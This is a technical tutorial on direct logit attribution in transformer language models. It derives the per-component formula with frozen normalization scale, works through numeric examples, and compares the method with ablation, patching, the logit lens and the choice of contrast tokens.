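# Direct logit attribution and the gap between direct and total effects

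## How a transformer's next-token scores are built up

Direct logit attribution is a method for dividing a language model's prediction among the parts of the model that produced it. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks' behavior by their internal workings. The method applies to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models. Each part of a transformer adds a vector to a running total that later parts use as input, and the model computes its final scores from that total. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can take the vector one part added and calculate how much that vector alone raises or lowers a given word's score. This takes little compute, since one ordinary run of the model provides the numbers for every part. It is harder to determine whether the numbers mean what people take them to mean.

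### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model family used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can be split differently depending on what comes before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space and two ("R" and "alph") otherwise. Experimenters therefore prefer names that are a single token, so that they have only one score to look at.

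That score is the logit. At each position in the text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, which can be any real number, and a higher logit means that the model favors the token more as the next one. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels, so we can learn very little from one logit alone. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as probable. Papers often give these differences in nats, where one nat corresponds to a factor of e.

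### The residual stream

Inside the model, each token position has its own vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the family, it is a list of 768 numbers. It starts out as the embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token (GPT-2 adds another for the position), and then passes through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each of these reads the current vector, computes an output and adds it back in. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step as

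z^l = z^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

where z^l is the residual stream after layer l, and a^l and m^l are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP parts. Apply this from the first layer to the last and the final vector is just the embedding plus every attention output plus every MLP output. Nothing overwrites anything. As Elhage and colleagues put it, information persists in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it, and the only way to delete something is to add a vector that points the other way.

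In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) summed the contributions of all attention heads and MLP layers to the answer's logit in models with three to four billion parameters. On each prompt, the sum was within 0.05 nats of the model's actual logit. This agreement shows that the terms account for the score in that run, but it is not evidence about what would happen if one of them were removed.

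Some recent models do not use a plain sum. The design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them with learned matrices between layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a scheme in which each layer reads a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes for each token. In such models, the vector a component writes may be mixed or reweighted before it reaches the output, so that vector alone does not show the component's contribution. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. The discussion below covers the ordinary single-stream transformer, which nearly all the experiments used.

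### Heads, neurons and features

An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and its output is the sum of one vector from each head. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the matrix can be split into one block per head. GPT-2 Small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so 144 heads each contribute a separate vector.

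Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information from one token position to another. Each head determines where to attend separately from what to copy. It computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at this and every earlier position, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and applies softmax to get a set of weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. It also computes a "value" vector at each of these positions, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix to get a vector that it adds to the residual stream. For example, a head at the end of a sentence might place most of its weight on an earlier "Mary" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". An earlier component can influence such a head by changing the information it copies or by changing only where it attends.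 In the second case, the earlier component's effect on the prediction appears entirely in the later head's output.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. The MLP layer's output is again a sum, in which each neuron contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by its activation.

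A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Researchers therefore also look for learned features, which are directions in the model's internal space that represent something recognizable, such as a language or a topic. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each of the model's internal vectors by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a number. Each active feature therefore adds a vector, as a neuron does, although the sum only approximates the original vector. Here, "component" can mean the embedding, a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a feature.

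### The last two steps: normalization and unembedding

Before the model computes its scores, it rescales the final residual vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned shift. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries instead. RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the modern model families that use it.

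The model then applies the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector, called an unembedding direction, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding direction with the normalized residual stream.

Without normalization, a component's share of a logit would be unambiguous. Elhage and colleagues point out that the normalization's mean subtraction, learned weights and learned shift are fixed operations that one can fold into the neighboring matrices. The division is harder to handle because its divisor depends on everything in the stream. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has two components, one writing (3, 0) and the other (0, 4). The root mean square of the total, (3, 4), is about 3.54, so after RMSNorm (with its learned weights set to one) the first component supplies 0.85. Removing the second component lowers the divisor to 2.12, and the first then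 supplies 1.41, though its own output has not changed. Removing one head among 144 will normally shift the divisor much less than this, but how much less has to be measured. Direct logit attribution avoids the problem by keeping the divisor at its value in the normal run.

### A running example: who gets the drink?

Much of the evidence comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They generated the sentences from fifteen templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

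The main measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of examples, but it gave the right name a probability of only 49 percent on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model. These figures are compatible because a model can rank "Mary" far above "John" and still spread much of its probability over other continuations, such as "the" or "his". The logit difference ignores those continuations and compares only the two names.

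Researchers have continued to use the task on other models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran it on models of up to 12 billion parameters.

### Ablation and patching

Direct logit attribution is calculated from a clean run, a pass through the model without any intervention. In ablation, we instead replace a component's output with something else, run the rest of the model, and measure how the prediction changes. The result depends on the replacement we choose.

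Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as if it were a constant, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the task. Zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments.

They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts used the same templates but contained three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer. A head's average output over these prompts still encodes that the head is passing on a name, but not which one.

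Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. McGrath and colleagues thought this was probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a vector that the model actually produces. A single replacement gives little information, so they ran the model with replacements from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the effects. This differs from mean ablation, which averages the outputs first and then runs the model with that average.

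Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts and leave whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every reference prompt had "Mary" as its answer, mean ablation would leave the effect of a head that passes on "Mary" mostly intact. An ablation result therefore depends on the choice of replacement, which *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists among the choices that papers often leave implicit.

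Patching is a more controlled version of the same idea. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure, which starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. For the running example, the second prompt could end "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt, saves one head's output, and substitutes it for that head's output in a run on the original prompt. If the logit difference drops, the head was carrying something that distinguishes the two prompts. Both prompts open with the same two names in the same order, so the difference must lie in who receives the drink. The experimenter can also insert the head's output from the original prompt into a run on the second prompt to see whether it restores the original answer. The two directions can give different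 results when either of two components is enough for the task. Replacing one component's output in the original run then changes nothing, because the other is still intact, but restoring one in the second run brings the answer back.

In ordinary patching, the change can affect every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the change only along chosen connections, such as from one head directly to the logits while all the other heads keep their original outputs.

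### Where the method came from

The earliest precursor of direct logit attribution is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows the token the model would predict if it stopped there. A year later, Elhage and colleagues credited the logit lens but argued that the residual stream is not the fundamental object, since it is only a sum of many outputs, and that it is more natural to connect each output to the logits separately. They already did this for single heads, and one of their diagrams shows the "logit effect" of a head in a two-layer toy model on successive tokens in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel.

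Wang and colleagues applied the idea to a trained language model performing the indirect object task. They first used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the logits. Then they projected the outputs of those heads onto the unembedding directions of the two names, and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). They caution in a footnote that these projections are not properly scaled because of the final LayerNorm. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) credits both papers with the method.

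In that first application, the projection agreed with an intervention that held the other heads fixed. Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation in which the other heads could respond. They removed all the heads they had identified as copying the right name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads copied the name instead. Gupta and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a 410-million-parameter model when they deliberately degraded ten heads by storing their weights at low precision. The heads' combined direct contribution to the right answer fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54. Both numbers in each comparison are correct, but they measure different effects, which raises the question of when a component's direct contribution matches the change in the prediction after the component is removed.

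## Computing direct logit attribution step by step

To compare a component's direct contribution with the effect of removing it, we first need an exact formula for the contribution. We derive it by rearranging the model's last two steps, normalization and unembedding, so that each component has its own term.

### The formula

Let x be the final residual vector at the position where the model predicts the next token, and let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be the vectors that the components added to it:

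x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of a token t is

logit(t) = u_t · (γ ⊙ x) / s

Here u_t is the token's unembedding direction, γ is the normalization's learned weight vector (its gain), ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and s is the root mean square of x. The gain can sit on either side of the dot product, so we can multiply the unembedding direction by γ and leave the stream alone. Researchers call this folding, and it only takes one pass over the weights, because γ and u_t do not change after training. Write w_t = γ ⊙ u_t for the folded direction. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so

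logit(t) = (w_t · c₁)/s + (w_t · c₂)/s + … + (w_t · cₙ)/s

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component. To attribute the logit difference between tokens A and B, we replace w_t with w = w_A − w_B. Gao and Gao state the result in this form.

LayerNorm takes two more adjustments, one for its mean subtraction and one for its learned shift β. Subtracting the average removes the part of x that points along (1, 1, …, 1). As *Further Comments*, a set of notes on the interpretability library TransformerLens, explains, a LayerNorm model does this every time it reads from the stream, so it never uses that direction at all. We can move this step to the other side of the dot product too, by subtracting from γ ⊙ u_t the average of its own entries. The shift adds u_t · β to the logit, which is the same number on every prompt. The general formula is then

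logit(t) = Σᵢ (w_t · cᵢ)/s + B_t

where w_t is the folded and centred direction, s is now the standard deviation of x's entries, and B_t = b_t + u_t · β is the folded bias (b_t being the unembedding's own bias, if the model has one).

The components' contributions depend on one another only through the scale s. Elhage and colleagues note that batch normalization, which uses a stored mean and variance after training, would fold into the weights completely. LayerNorm and RMSNorm do not, so direct logit attribution freezes s at its clean-run value and uses that value for every component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes this as replacing the last two steps with a matrix and a bias that vary with the input. The map from the stream to the logits is therefore linear on any one prompt but differs between prompts. If a head writes the same vector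 on two prompts, its contribution is larger on the prompt where s is smaller.

With s at its true value, and with the centring and the bias included, the terms add up to the true logit exactly. Papers often call the decomposition an approximation. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, refers to a "fixed-scale approximation" whose terms "approximately reconstruct" the logit. I think this wording misplaces the approximation, which enters when someone reads one term as the change that removing the component would cause, because removal would also change s. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* points out that the two calculations are equivalent in a model without LayerNorm. *READ* (2026), on video models, makes a similar distinction between decomposing a logit's value and finding the direction to which the logit is sensitive.

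In practice the sums are slightly off, probably because of rounding. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a total 0.04 above the model's logit difference of 4.31, and Gao and Gao found gaps of similar size.

### Where the biases go

The exact sum also needs every constant that the model adds along the way. Some of these constants are in the residual stream. Each attention head in a model like GPT-2 has a value bias, a fixed vector that the head adds to the value at every position. Since a head's attention weights add up to one, the weighted average contains this vector unchanged wherever the head attends, so it carries no information about what the head did on a particular prompt. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* therefore moves all the value biases in a layer into the layer's output bias:

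new b_O = b_O + Σ_h b_V^h W_O^h

where b_V^h and W_O^h are the value bias and output matrix of head h. The attention layer's output is then the sum of its heads plus this one vector. MLP layers have an output bias as well. All of these are part of x, so we project them and divide by s as we do with any other component. The library's code, listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), collects them in a separate row labeled "bias" when it splits the stream into heads and neurons.

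The folded bias B_t, by contrast, enters after the division and never passes through the residual stream, so it isn't part of any component's contribution. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) correctly keeps the unembedding bias as a separate term after the sum over components. Models with RMSNorm need neither bias folding nor centring, and the TransformerLens guidance is to switch both off for them.

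The library can also simplify the calculation by subtracting the average unembedding direction over the whole vocabulary from every token's direction. This changes all logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. It also removes the credit a component would otherwise get for raising every token's logit equally. Rushing and Nanda center their logits for this reason. A logit difference doesn't need this correction, because the average cancels when we subtract one token's direction from the other's.

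### A worked example

Suppose a model has an embedding, two heads and an MLP layer. Its residual stream has four dimensions. The model has no biases, and its RMSNorm has a gain of one in every dimension. The direction for "Mary" minus "John" is w = (1, −1, 0, 0), so a component favors "Mary" to the extent that the first entry of its output exceeds the second.

| Component | Vector it writes | Dot product with w | Contribution (divided by s = 3) |
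|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (5, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.67 |
| Head B | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −2 | −0.67 |
| MLP | (1, −2, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.00 |
| Sum | (5, −1, 1, 3) | 6 | 2.00 |

The scale comes from the bottom row. The squares of 5, −1, 1 and 3 add up to 36, their average is 9, and the square root of that is 3. The model would normalize the sum to (1.67, −0.33, 0.33, 1) and take the dot product with w, which gives 1.67 + 0.33 = 2. The contributions also add up to 2.

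The embedding gets a contribution of zero, although its two ones are part of the total from which we computed s. The attribution measures only what a component writes along w, and the component's effect on the scale goes into the shared divisor s.

Because the terms add, we can group them however we like. Gao and Gao did this for a 36-layer Qwen model that had to label a sentence after seeing twelve labeled examples. The right label's score exceeded the wrong one's by 0.68 nats on average. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats, attention in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a ranking of individual heads would have shown many small contributions and no dominant one.

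### Splitting components into smaller parts

The same argument works for any part whose output is itself a sum. An attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions plus that of the output bias:

w · a / s = Σ_h (w · o_h)/s + (w · b_O)/s

where a is the layer's output and o_h is what head h writes.

**Source tokens.** A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions to which it attends, so we can split it further. If A_j is the attention weight on position j, v_j the value vector there and W_O the head's output matrix, then

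contribution of position j through the head = A_j × (w · W_O v_j)/s

Suppose head A in the example puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", where the projected value W_O v is (6, 0, 0, 1), and 0.2 on "store", where it is (1, 0, 0, 1). The weighted sum is (5, 0, 0, 1), as in the table. "Mary" supplies 0.8 × 6/3 = 1.60 of the head's contribution, and "store" supplies 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used this formula to study prompts with two conflicting instructions, such as a system message that asks for at least ten sentences and a user message that asks for fewer than five. Zeng summed the contributions from each instruction's tokens, over all heads and layers, to the first token that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted. The system instruction's share was at least as large as the user instruction's in only 6.5 percent of prompts. When the prompt instead presented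 the two instructions as the views of a majority and a minority, the majority's share was at least as large as the minority's in 71 percent.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses this calculation to find heads in which the lower-priority instruction contributes more than the higher-priority one. It then scales up the value vectors of the higher-priority tokens and scales down those of the others. With the attention weights held fixed, doubling v_j doubles position j's contribution through that head without changing the other positions' contributions. On one benchmark of conflicting instructions, the edit raised the rate at which models obeyed the system instruction from under 18 percent to as much as 92 percent.

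In this formula, a token's contribution is the contribution of its position, and by the middle of the network the vector at that position holds much more than the token itself. In the models that Gao and Gao studied, for instance, earlier heads had copied the class of the preceding sentence into the residual stream at each label word. A large contribution from a label position therefore does not mean that the label word alone produced it.

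**Neurons.** If m_k is a neuron's activation and r_k its output vector, the neuron's contribution is

m_k × (w · r_k)/s

The factor w · r_k depends only on the weights, so Elhage and colleagues could describe a neuron's direct influence on every logit without running the model. The prompt determines how strongly the neuron fires and the value of s. TransformerLens can also save memory by projecting the neurons' output vectors onto w before multiplying by the activations. A layer can have thousands of neurons, and this order avoids storing a full vector for each one at every position.

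In the example, the MLP's vector could come from one neuron with activation 2 and output vector (1, −1, 0, 0) and another with activation 1 and output vector (−1, 0, 0, 1). They contribute 1.33 and −0.33, so the second neuron favors "John", which isn't visible in the layer's total of 1.00.

**Features.** In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a vector v is a matrix of decoder directions times a list of feature activations, plus a decoder bias. If f_k is the activation of feature k, d_k its decoder direction and b_dec the bias, we can write

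v = Σ_k f_k d_k + b_dec + e

where e is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Projecting each part gives

w · v / s = Σ_k f_k (w · d_k)/s + (w · b_dec)/s + (w · e)/s

The last term, the error, has to stay in the sum. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds head B's output, (−1, 1, 0, 0), as 0.9 times a feature that points in the same direction. The feature then contributes −0.60 and the error −0.07, and without the error the parts no longer add up to the head's −0.67. The error along w may be larger than this even when the autoencoder rebuilds most of the vector, because its training does not single out w.

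This formula assumes that v is one component's output. Many autoencoders are instead trained on the residual stream after a given layer, where v is the sum of everything written so far. Listing those features alongside the earlier heads and MLP layers would count the same writes twice.

One can also split w instead of the components. He et al. trained an autoencoder on the unembedding directions and used its features to break down each layer's contribution. They gave a small Qwen model the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to" and compared "verify" with "assume". Ordinary attribution gave the final layer 0.7 logits in favor of "verify". At that layer, features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5 logits, but features for "assume" and similar verbs, along with some others, canceled most of this. A modest contribution can therefore be the sum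 of large opposing ones, and one can't tell from the total alone whether this has happened.

### How this differs from the logit lens

The logit lens, by contrast, decodes the accumulated stream after a layer, including everything earlier layers wrote. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that attribution identifies which components write the answer into the stream, while the lens shows where the answer becomes visible.

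TransformerLens's documentation illustrates the lens on a one-million-parameter model with the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". Before the first layer, 4,442 tokens score higher than "road". The number falls to 78 before the seventh of the eight layers, rises to 387 before the eighth, and falls to 6 after it. These counts show how the prediction develops, but a layer may move "road" up the ranking by lowering the scores of competing tokens.

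Subtracting one lens reading from the next does not recover each layer's attribution if the lens recomputes the scale at each layer, as it usually does. In the four-dimensional example, if the two heads are in an attention layer before the MLP, the stream after attention is (4, 1, 1, 2), with a root mean square of 2.35.

| Point in the model | Lens, scale recomputed | Lens, scale frozen at 3 |
|---|---|---|
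| After the embedding | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| After the MLP | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the recomputed scale, attention seems to add 1.28 and the MLP 0.72, but their attributions are 1.00 each, as the frozen column shows. Recomputing the scale is a reasonable way to find what the model would output if it stopped at each point, but the difference between successive readings combines a layer's write with the change in the divisor.

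The current TransformerLens code recomputes the scale for the lens and freezes it for attribution. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, which documents an older version, describes only the frozen scale. Both scales give "road" the same ranks, because dividing every token's score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The choice of scale matters when we read the scores as logits or turn them into probabilities.

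### Common errors

Adding up all the contributions and comparing the total with the model's logit catches most mistakes. One of the easiest mistakes to make is normalizing each component separately, which divides each vector by its own root mean square. In the example, this gives 0 for the embedding, 1.96 for head A, −2.83 for head B and 2.45 for the MLP. The total is 1.58 when it should be 2. Worse, head B now has the largest contribution in absolute size, although it had the smallest of the three nonzero contributions. Dividing each vector by its own size removes how much the component wrote, so head B would still get −2.83 if its output were a hundred times larger.

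TransformerLens includes a warning against this, and its attribution function uses the single cached scale. But the same file gives the shorthand "final_ln(residual_stack_item) W_U" for looking at a component's effect on all tokens, and a user who typed that literally would make this mistake.

Some papers leave the normalization out. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* does so in its derivation, and the score in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) replaces the normalization's local effect with the identity, which leaves the head's write unchanged. Omitting the divisor makes every contribution on a prompt too large or too small by the same factor. This doesn't change rankings or shares such as Zeng's, but it may distort comparisons between prompts. If the gain is missing, the direction is wrong, because γ stretches some dimensions more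 than others. TransformerLens users can omit the gain by accident, because the library's attribution function never multiplies by it and relies on the user having folded it into the unembedding when loading the model.

Omitting the folded bias or counting it more than once gives the wrong total. Suppose the bias favored "Mary" over "John" by 0.3 in the example. The model's logit difference would be 2.3, but the four components would still add up to 2.0. A researcher who forgot the bias might look for a missing component. If the researcher instead applied the full unembedding step, including the bias, to each component, the bias would be counted four times and the total would be 3.2. The bias cancels in a logit difference only if it is the same for both tokens.

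The array of results can be misread even when the total is correct. The TransformerLens documentation computes contributions to "road" for ten components at each of seven token positions. It takes the index of the largest of the seventy numbers, looks it up in the list of components, and reports the attention output of the fourth layer. This is wrong because the index counts through all seven positions of the first component before it reaches the second. The largest number belongs to the embedding at the position of "cross", which predicts the word after "cross" and has no direct effect on the prediction at the end of the prompt.

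## Choosing what to compare the logit with

In the formula w · cᵢ / s, the researcher chooses w and the rest comes from the model. Part of every logit has no effect on the model's predictions, so the direction of the predicted token is a poor choice for w, though an obvious one. It divides that token's whole logit among the components, including the part that has no effect.

### The arbitrary part of a logit

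Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. If we subtract a fixed vector a from every token's unembedding direction, every logit falls by a · h, where h is the normalized final vector, so no probability changes on any prompt. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, used this freedom to compress models with less damage. For the small model Phi-4-mini, they subtracted four times the average unembedding direction from every token's direction, and the model's predictions before compression stayed the same up to rounding.

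The attributions do change, because each component's contribution to a raw logit falls by a · (γ ⊙ cᵢ)/s, which differs between components. If the vectors γ ⊙ cᵢ are linearly independent, we can choose a to give the components any contributions we like. Two models with the same components and predictions can therefore give opposite rankings of how much each head raised the logit of "Mary".

Training doesn't determine the value of a either. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that the average logit is the dot product of h with the average unembedding direction, and that removing this average leaves the loss and its gradients unchanged. The paper cites earlier work that traces the shared offset in trained models to the Adam optimizer. A raw logit therefore includes a by-product of the optimizer.

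Some models, including Google's Gemma 4, are an exception because they apply the function 30 · tanh(logit/30) to each logit before the softmax. In these models, a constant added to every logit does affect the probabilities, and a difference computed before this step is too large. For example, logits of 20 and 18 become 17.5 and 16.1, so their difference shrinks from 2 to 1.4. The rest of this section assumes a model without this step.

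### Four targets

Write ℓ_A for the logit of token A, and Z for the sum of exp(ℓ) over the vocabulary. The usual candidates are

- the raw logit, ℓ_A
- the centred logit, ℓ_A minus the average logit over the vocabulary
- the logit difference, ℓ_A − ℓ_B, for some contrast token B
- the log-probability, log p_A = ℓ_A − log Z

A logit difference is also a difference in log-probabilities, because both tokens share the same Z:

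log p_A − log p_B = (ℓ_A − log Z) − (ℓ_B − log Z) = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

Centring removes log Z in the same way, so a centred logit equals the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses this to obtain centred logits from commercial services that release only log-probabilities. Log-probabilities alone don't determine the raw logits, because they don't include log Z.

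To see how much the choice matters, suppose a model's only tokens are "Mary", "John", "the" and "his". Head X adds 2 to the logits of both names, head Y subtracts 1 from the logit of "John", and the rest of the model contributes zero. The logits are then 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| Target | Head X | Head Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of "Mary" | 2 | 0 | X |
| Centred logit of "Mary" | 1 | 0.25 | X |
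| "Mary" minus "John" | 0 | 1 | Y |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 0.57 or 0.72 | 0.17 or 0.33 | X |

Head Y gets no credit under the raw logit, although it makes "Mary" more probable by suppressing a competitor. Centring gives it a little credit, but only because the example's vocabulary is tiny. With 50,000 tokens, lowering one logit by 1 lowers the average by only 0.00002, so Y's score would be practically zero and X's would be practically 2. Centring subtracts a component's average effect on the whole vocabulary, and two names barely change that average.

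The log-probability row has two numbers per head because log Z does not split into a sum over components. Adding X before Y raises the log-probability of "Mary" by 0.57, and adding X after Y raises it by 0.72. The ranking also depends on the rest of the model. If other components had already put both names at 5, adding X first would gain only 0.006 and adding Y first would gain 0.38, because the names would already have nearly all the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation and note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point, so plain probabilities saturate too.

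Log-probability does have an additive stand-in. As Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out, its gradient subtracts a probability-weighted average over all tokens. We can therefore hold the clean run's probabilities fixed and use

w = w_A − Σ_v p_v w_v

In the example, this gives 0.33 for X and 0.22 for Y. These numbers predict only the effect of small changes, and they add up to the log-probability plus the entropy of the prediction.

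Nguyen also measured how much the choice of target matters, though for input tokens and with a gradient-based method. On 120 questions, the ranking of prompt tokens by their effect on the answer's logit correlated at only 0.57 with the ranking by their effect on its log-probability.

### What a contrast token hides

Philosophers and psychologists have long held that people explain why one thing happened by comparing it with another that did not, often without mentioning the alternative. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of this research, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because it is a reason to do either. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applied this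 idea to find which input words made a language model predict one token instead of another.

An attention head can help explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "the" while contributing equally to the logits of "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023) argue in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that a head that raises all names shouldn't count as part of the mechanism for the indirect object task. They recommend the logit difference partly because it cancels the contributions of such heads. I agree if the question is how the model chooses between the two names. But GPT-2 Small also gives much of its probability to other continuations, so the choice of a name over "the" is a large part of why it wrote "Mary". The difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits leaves that choice out.

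The choice of comparison can affect which words an explanation tool highlights. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that scores heads by their direct contribution to the difference between two candidate answers' logits, then highlights the words the selected head attends to. A head that raised both logits equally would score zero.

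A logit difference also doesn't show which token's logit changed. A contribution of 1 might come from raising "Mary", lowering "John", or raising both by different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual tokens too, for which centred logits are suitable. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) studies prompts that state something false, and examines the logits of the prompt's false answer and the true answer both separately and as a difference.

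### Runner-ups and groups of tokens

Ordinary text often has no designated wrong answer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used the model's second most likely token as the contrast, which works at every position without any task design. However, what the contrast measures changes from one prompt to the next. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's top two tokens were "bottom" and "top", so the difference isolates a choice of meaning. After "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist", they were "Church" and "church", so the difference isolates capitalization. Averaging contributions over such prompts therefore combines measurements of unrelated things.

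The margin over the runner-up is also often small. If two large contributions almost cancel, one component's share of the total can be several hundred percent, and a small error can reverse the total's sign.

Several contrast tokens can be better than one. The general form is a weighted sum of logits, Σ_v α_v ℓ_v. Adding a constant k to every logit changes it by k · Σ_v α_v, so the arbitrary constant cancels exactly when the weights add up to zero. Any such target is still additive over components. In the four-token example, some possibilities are

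| Target | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" minus the average of "the" and "his" | 2 | 0 |
| Average of both names minus the average of "the" and "his" | 2 | −0.5 |
| "Mary" minus the average of the other three | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Comparing the average logit of the names with that of the other words isolates the step of favoring names over other words, which "Mary" minus "John" largely cancels out. He et al. use a similar contrast for a prompt that doesn't reveal Alice's favorite color, comparing words such as "unknown" and "unclear" with the names of colors.

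Averaging the logits of a group of words gives a word with almost no probability the same weight as a likely one, so a long list of implausible alternatives can dominate the result. Taking the logarithm of the group's summed probabilities would avoid this, but the contributions would no longer sum to the total.

### Swapping the roles of the tokens

Even with a sensible contrast, a head may raise the logit for "Mary" more than the logit for "John" on every prompt, whoever receives the drink. On prompts where "Mary" is right, this looks as if the head helps identify the recipient. Using prompts where each name is right half the time, and always measuring the right name's logit minus the wrong one's, makes this constant bias cancel out in the average.

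We can swap the roles in more than one way. Exchanging the names everywhere in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", but it is still the first name in the sentence, so a head that always copies the first name would get full credit on both prompts without using any information about who gave the drink. If we change only the giver, the right answer becomes the second name, and this head's contributions cancel across the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list these variations for patching, where they matter for the same reason.

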